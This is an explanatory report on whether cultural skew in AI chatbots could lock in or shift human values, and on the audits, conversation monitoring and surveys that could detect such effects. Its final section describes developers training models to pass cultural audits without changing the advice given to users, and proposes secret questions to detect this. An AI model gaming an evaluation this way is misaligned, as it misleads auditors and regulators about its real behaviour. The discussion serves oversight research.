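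Governments might not be able to help, because they could stop needing people too. States have had to consider their citizens' interests partly because they relied on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state living on the profits of AI companies could become similarly unresponsive. If voters asked such a state to protect their culture from AI, doing so would give it more control over what they read and hear.

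This scenario is almost the opposite of present values becoming fixed. Culture might change faster than ever, but people's inability to direct it would last. A cultural skew could give some societies' ideas a head start, because AI systems would already handle them well. But the argument would be just as strong if the first systems had been perfectly neutral.

The scenario also requires that AI replace people in most important roles, and that people notice this over a long period but fail to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give people time to adapt, and laws requiring human judges, soldiers and teachers would keep society partly dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken such laws, because countries and companies that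 insisted on human involvement would fall behind those that didn't.

### Fewer cultures, weaker selection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks something similar has been happening for centuries without AI. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that the world once had very many small peasant cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed many of those whose customs worked badly, and other cultures copied the successful ones. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few large cultures that increasingly resemble one another. Peace and prosperity also let a culture survive for a long time with customs that will eventually harm it. Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that selection no longer corrects, not movement towards an AI system's values.

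A small loss of variety could matter because, in simple models of selection, the average improves each generation in proportion to the variance between groups. If AI reduced every difference between cultures to 80% of its original size, as in one of the earlier illustrations, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, would fall to 64% of its original value. Selection would then work about a third more slowly, assuming the differences AI reduced were the ones that affect which cultures thrive.

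Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. Fertility is now too low to sustain the population in countries as different as Brazil, Iran and South Korea, and no large modern society has found a dependable way to reverse the trend. His argument could explain this, but so could simpler causes, such as the cost of housing and the time that education takes. The World Values Survey also found that national values moved apart overall after 1981, which counts against the idea that they have already merged. Hanson could reply that countries may disagree about homosexuality or obedience and still share the habits that matter most for their survival, such as long schooling and late marriage.

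Hanson doesn't expect the dominant culture to last forever. He thinks small religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish in America and the ultra-Orthodox in Israel, may eventually replace it if they can keep their members. Many of these groups restrict modern technology, so a skewed chatbot would have little influence on them. If Hanson is right, AI that made the mainstream more uniform might hasten its replacement rather than make its values permanent.

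### What could undo a lock-in

The historical record is the strongest evidence against lock-in. Daryani and colleagues studied 40 countries over periods of about two decades at most, and only four had changed little. Six had reversed course, which a model extending the earlier trend would not have predicted. The researchers also cite work showing that several former Soviet republics moved towards traditional and survival values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. Generations of government control over schools and newspapers did not keep official Soviet values intact through the collapse.

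New generations are another reason values rarely stay fixed. People who hold the old views die, and their children grow up in different conditions. AI might weaken this effect if teenagers everywhere asked the same few systems for advice while forming their values. But schools and churches have also reached most children in many countries, and many of those children later rejected what they were taught. In the kind of institution Finnveden and colleagues describe, by contrast, the AI officials would have no children and would never retire. Disagreement from new human generations would matter only if people still had some way to remove these officials.

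Rebellion is an important check even on a totalitarian state, because the state needs people to staff its police and army, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated surveillance and weapons would weaken this check, since a government could detect a protest early and stop it without relying on soldiers. This is the most convincing reason to think that AI could make a regime last longer than its predecessors, and it has very little to do with the cultural values in a chatbot's answers.

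Competition makes it hard for any single set of values to last, because states and companies that spend resources on preserving a fixed set may fall behind those that don't. A global institution with no serious rivals could avoid this pressure. Several rival powers could also each fix their own values, leaving the world divided but no longer changing. Today's AI market is far from either outcome.

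Some changes might be irreversible even if values elsewhere could still change. *Is there a looming Cultural Omnicide?*, a forum essay, claims that about 90% of human culture could soon die out, partly because most cultures are missing from AI training data. It doesn't explain where that figure comes from. Its main example is a tribe in the Brazilian Amazon whose young people supposedly abandoned their customs after getting internet access. That example concerns the internet more than AI, and a commenter points out that the tribe sued the *New York Times* over the original report.

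In the replies, one commenter suggests recording threatened cultures so that people can revive them later, and another answers that this would only be re-enactment. Hebrew is a partial counterexample. It became an everyday spoken language again after many centuries, but Jewish communities had kept reading, writing and praying in it throughout. A custom that survives only in a training dataset would be much harder to revive.

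### How much does cultural skew add?

Cultural skew in AI systems probably does very little to make value lock-in more likely. Whether anyone could fix values for good depends mainly on how capable AI becomes, who controls it, and whether people can still replace the institutions that use it. Making chatbots perfectly neutral would barely change any of these. If cultures converged, countries might find it slightly easier to agree on a single world institution, but countries with similar family values can still fight over territory and trade.

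Skew could matter more for which values get locked in than for whether lock-in happens. No founding document covers everything. Suppose a future government lets AI systems run its hospitals, courts and welfare offices under a charter that promises dignity and freedom to everyone. The charter would probably not say whether an adult son may overrule his mother's wish to die at home, or whether a grandmother who raises a child counts as its parent. The AI systems would decide thousands of such cases, using their default values where the law gave no answer. If those defaults favoured the values of one group of societies when the government adopted the systems, that skew could last as long as the systems did.

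Founders skilled enough to preserve values for thousands of years could presumably find and correct a cultural skew first, if they cared about it. It would be more worrying if people hurriedly built an institution from models that nobody had audited in most of the languages the models work in, and then made it difficult to change. Today's governments are far from handing that much authority to such an institution.

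A weaker form of entrenchment is much more plausible than permanent lock-in and would not require a world government. An agency that builds its procedures around one model might keep that model's assumptions for decades, as banks and tax offices have kept old software because replacing it was expensive and risky. Regular updates to consumer chatbots would not prevent this. The agency might still be applying the family norms of the 2020s to people born in the 2040s, who could not switch to a different agency.

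## What monitoring would show these effects early?

Regular audits could reveal a change in a model's values within days of its release, and summaries of real conversations could show within months which users it reaches. Changes in people's own values would take years to appear, and national surveys would probably be among the last places to show them. Parts of this monitoring already exist, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to be recording people's AI use and values together, in many countries, year after year.

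### Auditing every major release

In an audit, researchers put the same questions to each new model and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. New models arrive so often that a single study soon describes a product few people still use. Companies can also silently update a model they host without renaming it. Nguyen and Ahmad allowed for this by recording when they collected the models' answers and checking for changes later. They found none, but auditors would still have to repeat the test between releases.

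The values a model expresses can shift noticeably from one release to the next. On one scale in Anthropic's July 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.09 standard deviations, while Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24. People who switched to the newer model therefore got replies that were, on average, about a third of a standard deviation more cautious. A shift of that size in the values a model expresses about family duty or obedience would matter. Anthropic suggests measuring models this way before and after release to catch unintended changes.

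Auditors should ask AI systems for advice as well as survey answers. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet, both as survey items and as requests for advice, and compared its answers with data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a country's people rate abortion 1 out of 10 and half rate it 10, the average is 5.5, the same as in a country where half choose 5 and half choose 6. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) therefore compares the full spread of a model's answers with that of people's answers, and averages over several wordings.

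Auditors should publish an estimate of each audit's noise, such as the noise-to-signal ratio described earlier. Suppose that rewording a question typically moves a model's answer by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. If auditors average 30 wordings for each of two releases, they can reliably detect a change of about 0.36 points on that question. If they also average over 20 such questions, they can detect a change of about 0.08 points, provided the errors are independent. An audit with 55 questions, 20 languages, 30 wordings and ten repetitions would need 330,000 answers per model. That is realistic, since the study that simulated Saudi and American respondents collected 288,000.

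Auditors can also check whether a model portrays countries as more alike than they are. Daryani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed only 65% of the real spread between countries on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values. But they found no significant narrowing in five of the eight combinations of model and axis. They published their code and the models' answers, so others could repeat the test on every new release.

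### Watching real conversations

An audit can't show who asks AI systems for advice about family or faith, or how often. Only AI companies have records of these conversations across users, and users expect them to stay private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's method for studying conversations without having people read them. A Claude model notes the topic, language or other features of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar conversations and discards any group with too few users. A model then summarizes each remaining group, and another check removes summaries that contain private information. Researchers see only the summaries and the size of each group.

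Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It sorted 94% of them correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. They also found that elder care came up more often in Japanese and Chinese conversations than in others, so a chatbot's assumptions about ageing parents would matter more in those languages.

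Huang and colleagues used a privacy-preserving method of this kind to list the values Claude expresses. To monitor cultural influence, researchers could ask a narrower question. For example, they could measure what share of replies in conversations about caring for a parent treat the decision as the user's alone, and whether that share differs between Hindi and English. They could also separate users who had stated a view from those who hadn't.

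The wording of such questions can produce false findings. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model told to find something in every conversation will find it. For example, Claude might conclude that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. It might also assign a culture's values to advice about a broken printer if asked which culture's values the reply expresses. Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing "not applicable" as an answer, but they can't read the conversations to check Claude's answers.

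Privacy rules also hide small groups. If a language accounts for 0.01% of conversations, a random sample of 250,000 will contain about 25 in that language, probably too few for researchers to be allowed to see them as a group. Daepp and Slaughter's study of 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot likewise left out countries with fewer than 50 users. Monitors could collect more conversations in small languages. In its July study, Anthropic sampled about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, but only in its 20 most common languages.

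Language is also a poor substitute for country, since someone writing in Spanish could be in Madrid or Lima. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) sorted a large public collection of conversations by language because the collection didn't record users' countries. A second collection recorded where participants were born and where they lived, but it had only 8,011 conversations.

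### Why national surveys are slow

Suppose researchers survey a country twice, with a new random sample each time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, they need about:

people per survey = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detecting a real change. The 2 is there because chance affects both samples.

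| Change to detect (*d*) | People needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.025 | 25,100 |

Many national samples in the World Values Survey have between 1,000 and 2,000 people. With 1,200, the smallest change researchers can reliably detect is about 0.11 standard deviations. Most surveys need more people than this calculation suggests, because interviewers often visit several households in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble each other.

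In the earlier illustration, a society that scored 2 moved each year 1% of the way towards an AI system that scored 7. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2, surveys of 1,200 people could detect the change after about five years. If only a fifth of the population used the system and nobody else moved, detection would take about 26 years. If everyone used it but moved only 0.1% of the way each year, detection would take about 47 years. The last two figures assume that nothing pulls people back.

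For half of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, three or four surveys over roughly two decades were not enough to classify how values had moved. The surveys also come at irregular intervals. India's last two were in 2012 and 2023, so comparing them can't separate changes after ChatGPT's release from changes in the decade before it.

Survey organisers fix most questions years in advance so that answers stay comparable. The European Values Study (2023) published an agreement that set a deadline of October 2023 for the questions it would share with the World Values Survey. The latest World Values Survey began in January 2024 and should run until the end of 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. European fieldwork started in December 2025 (European Values Study, *Survey 2026*). These surveys could still provide a baseline in countries where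 few people used AI when the interviewers came.

### Following the same people

A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, can detect smaller changes because differences between people no longer add as much noise. If *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the number needed is:

people in the panel = 15.7 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *d*²

If *r* is 0.7, a panel of about 1,880 people can detect a change of 0.05, while separate surveys would need 6,280 people each time. To compare the change among AI users with the change among non-users, researchers would need about 3,770 people in each group.

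*World Value Survey*, a project page for a Dutch panel survey led by Mark Boukes, describes interviews that let researchers compare the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026. The first two rounds came before ChatGPT, so they would show how people's values were already changing. But Dutch values are fairly close to those most language models express, so even a strong influence from the models might barely change them, and a panel in Nigeria or India would be more informative.

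AI use is hard to measure. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* describes test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". "Daily" use was also too broad a category, because people who used AI once a day differed strongly from those who used it many times a day. An expert group at the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, has recommended a common definition of AI for household surveys, which would make results easier to compare across countries.

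A study of values would also need to record which AI system people use, in which language and for what, because someone who uses a chatbot only for spreadsheets gets little advice from it about subjects like marriage. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey* shows that researchers can follow AI users and non-users through six rounds. Teenagers would be the most important group to follow, but the World Values Survey excludes anyone under 18. Researchers would have to add new 13-year-olds every year, or the panel would grow older without showing how the next generation differs.

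Collections of writing and speech could show these effects earlier than questionnaires. The most useful texts would be ones people wrote without AI, such as handwritten exam essays on the same subjects each year in several countries. If these essays grew more alike, the writers themselves would have changed, or possibly what their schools taught. Similarity that grew only in AI-assisted texts might come just from the software's wording.

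For small languages, the best early sign is which language parents speak to their children. UNESCO's framework for judging how endangered a language is lists this first among its nine factors. The number of speakers may stay steady for decades after parents stop passing a language on, because the adults who speak it are still alive. A yearly survey could ask which language parents use with their youngest child, which one the child answers in, and which one the child uses with a chatbot.

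### Telling whether AI was the cause

Values change for many reasons, so researchers need to compare people who differ in their exposure to AI but are otherwise similar. Staggered launches can help. Suppose a chatbot becomes fluent in one region's language a year before another's. If acceptance of living alone rises by 0.3 points that year in the first region and by 0.2 in the second, that suggests an effect of 0.1 points. But companies often launch first where people are richer or keener on new technology, and values may already be changing faster there. A study of cable television in India checked for this by comparing how attitudes were changing before cable arrived.

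Researchers can also treat the release of a new model as a launch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied a sample of conversations from just before and just after a Claude release, and Qiu and colleagues looked for sudden changes in WildChat after GPT updates. Such comparisons can show the effect of replacing one model with another, but not the effect of AI as a whole, because the users already had AI before the update.

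Outages are less useful for studying values, even though nobody chooses which users to cut off. Most end within hours, and users can switch to another chatbot. Heavy demand can also cause an outage, so the people affected may be unusually busy. At best, an outage could show whether people's momentary priorities change when they have to decide without AI.

Bans last longer. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in April 2023. Researchers could compare Italians with people in similar countries during those weeks, but determined users, probably the heaviest ones, could get around the block. Publicity about the ban may also have changed what people thought of AI. Four weeks without ChatGPT would reveal little about values that take years to form. Countries with permanent bans usually also differ from others in politics and media, so they make poor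 comparisons.

Assigning access to AI at random avoids most of these problems. Where AI is already common, the fairest version may be to offer a free subscription to a randomly chosen half of the participants. But some of them would decline, and some people in the other half would use AI anyway. If the offer increased use by 30 percentage points and AI changed users' values by 0.05 standard deviations, the two halves would differ by only 0.015 standard deviations on average. Researchers would need about 70,000 people in each half to detect that difference with a single measurement at the end.

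A trial that gives people access to AI at random would still miss effects on a whole society. If AI changes films, schoolbooks and neighbours' opinions, it also affects people without a subscription. Their values would shift too, so the trial would underestimate the total effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving access to whole towns at random, though they would need many towns.

Comparing heavy users with light users is the cheapest method and the easiest to misread. A young Nigerian who already wants to live alone may be more likely to ask a chatbot about it. If heavy users are 0.20 standard deviations more individualist than light users in 2026, but were already 0.17 more individualist in 2020, at most 0.03 of the gap appeared after ChatGPT's release. That increase could also have other causes, such as people moving to cities.

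Comparing changes in people's answers across survey questions can help separate the effects of AI from those of modernisation in general. The ten-country study found that chatbots were more individualist than the public about marriage but less individualist about authority at work. If chatbots are changing people's views, heavy users should become more individualist about marriage and less individualist about authority at work. If they become more individualist about everything, education or city life is a more likely explanation. A stronger test would compare users of two chatbots that lean in different directions.

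### A small set of early signs

A monitoring programme with 100 questions in 60 countries would produce 6,000 comparisons. Even if nothing had changed, about 300 would look significant at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore choose a few signs in advance and state what result would count as evidence against each effect.

| Possible effect | What to measure | Would count for it | Would count against it |
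|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Values of the same people before and after they start using AI | Users move towards the models' answers, in whichever direction each question leans | Non-users change just as much, or users already differed before they started |
| Convergence between countries | Spread of national averages among users and among similar non-users | The spread shrinks faster among users | The spread changes equally in both groups, or grows among users |
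| Convergence within a country | Variety in people's values and in their unaided writing | Both become less varied, mainly among users | Only AI-assisted writing becomes less varied |
| Entrenchment | How many years models' answers trail behind the newest surveys | The lag grows with each release | The lag stays the same or shrinks |
| Unequal benefit | Success at the same tasks, and their cost, in different languages | The gap widens over several releases, and people switch language to get better service | The gap narrows, and more people use AI in their own language |
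| Language loss | Language that parents speak to children under five | It declines faster than before AI, mainly in families that use chatbots | It declines at the old rate, or equally in families without AI |

A null result counts against an effect only if the study was large enough to detect it. Under the earlier assumptions, a panel of 500 people could detect a change of about 0.1 but would usually miss one of 0.05. Some signs can also improve while others worsen. For example, AI could become much better in Odia, which would reduce unequal benefit, while drawing Odia speakers towards values few of them hold now, which would increase drift.

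Some signs would justify action sooner than others. If an audit finds that a new model's answers in Bengali are much more individualist than its predecessor's, the developer can correct the model before anyone shows that users have changed. A fall in the number of parents speaking Hakka to their children is much harder to reverse, so it would be risky to wait for firm proof that AI was the cause.

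### Who is watching in late 2026

Anthropic has published the most about the values its models express, but it hasn't measured how they affect users' own values. It has suggested using its AI interviewer to connect the two. Anthropic reports that almost 81,000 people in 159 countries took part in one set of these interviews, in 70 languages. Its privacy terms also allow it to compare the answers of people who take part more than once. The participants are volunteers who use Claude, so they don't represent whole countries, but repeated interviews with a fixed values questionnaire could show whether long-term users' values change.

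OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) provides regular statistics on ChatGPT use, based on messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers topics, age groups and which countries send the most messages per person, but the page does not describe any measure of the values in ChatGPT's replies.

Outside researchers have begun to get access to company data. Anthropic (2026) let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). The teams studied how people work with AI, how they feel while using it, and how much time it saves, but none set out to compare cultures. Most audits of cultural skew still come from academics who publish once, often after the models they tested have been replaced.

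The European Union has more power to demand information. On 31 August 2026 it placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of its Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI has four months to comply, after which it must assess risks, undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and give approved researchers access to data.

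*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. It is unclear how much the duties will reveal about private conversations, such as one about whether to leave home. The law names risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, among others, but not gradual changes in cultural values. It also concerns risks within the EU, where people's values are closer to those of most models than the values of people in much of Africa and Asia.

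In its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO asks governments to examine how AI affects culture, especially through language technology. The recommendation is not binding, and governments that follow it would still have to pay for the research. Survey organisations already have much of the expertise. The World Values Survey measures values, and Gallup is asking about AI use and attitudes in more than 140 countries in 2026. Asking the same people both sets of questions every year would fill the largest gap in monitoring.

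### Privacy, cost and control

The cultural details that monitors need can also identify people. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) explains that removing names isn't enough, because someone's phrasing, interests and cultural references can together reveal who they are. Summaries also carry some risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from the kind that Clio produces.

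Before publishing the summaries from its pilot, Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. They failed, though they linked one group of conversations to popular open-source software. Anthropic now plans to require many more users in each group, which would protect people better but hide more small communities.

The pilot also drew a separate random sample for each study, which makes it harder to connect information about one person. The samples therefore can't show whether someone changes over several years. A panel whose members agreed to share their conversations and their answers to a values questionnaire would be ethically safer than secretly tracking users, but the people who agreed might be less concerned about privacy, or more trusting of AI, than everyone else.

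Computing is a small part of the cost. At Clio's 2024 prices, processing 250,000 conversations would cost about $122. But Anthropic found its pilot slow and demanding because staff had to help design the questions and review every summary. Panels would cost far more. Interviewing 7,540 people in each of 20 countries at $30 per interview would cost about $4.5 million a round.

Control over the data is another problem. Anthropic could not veto the teams' conclusions, but it had the final say on which summaries they received. It redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards. It also dropped the results of one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. These reasons seem sensible, but outsiders can't fully check them.

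### Training for the test

Once an audit affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to train its models to do well on it. It could teach a model to match Indian averages on published survey questions without changing the advice the model gives Indian users. The model would then look less skewed, and regulators might stop paying attention. Johnson argues more generally that benchmarks shape what models appear to be as well as measuring them.

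Auditors could keep some questions secret, replace a few each year, and submit them through ordinary accounts so companies can't recognise the test. They would still need a fixed set of questions to compare models over time. The European and World Values surveys use a shared core of questions plus separate parts to solve a similar comparison problem.

Comparing a model's results on the public and secret questions could help show whether its developer trained it for the test. For example, if its average distance from Indian respondents falls from 2.0 points to 0.5 on the public questions but only to 1.8 on the secret ones, the developer has probably done so. A user in Chennai who asks about leaving home may then get much the same advice as before.
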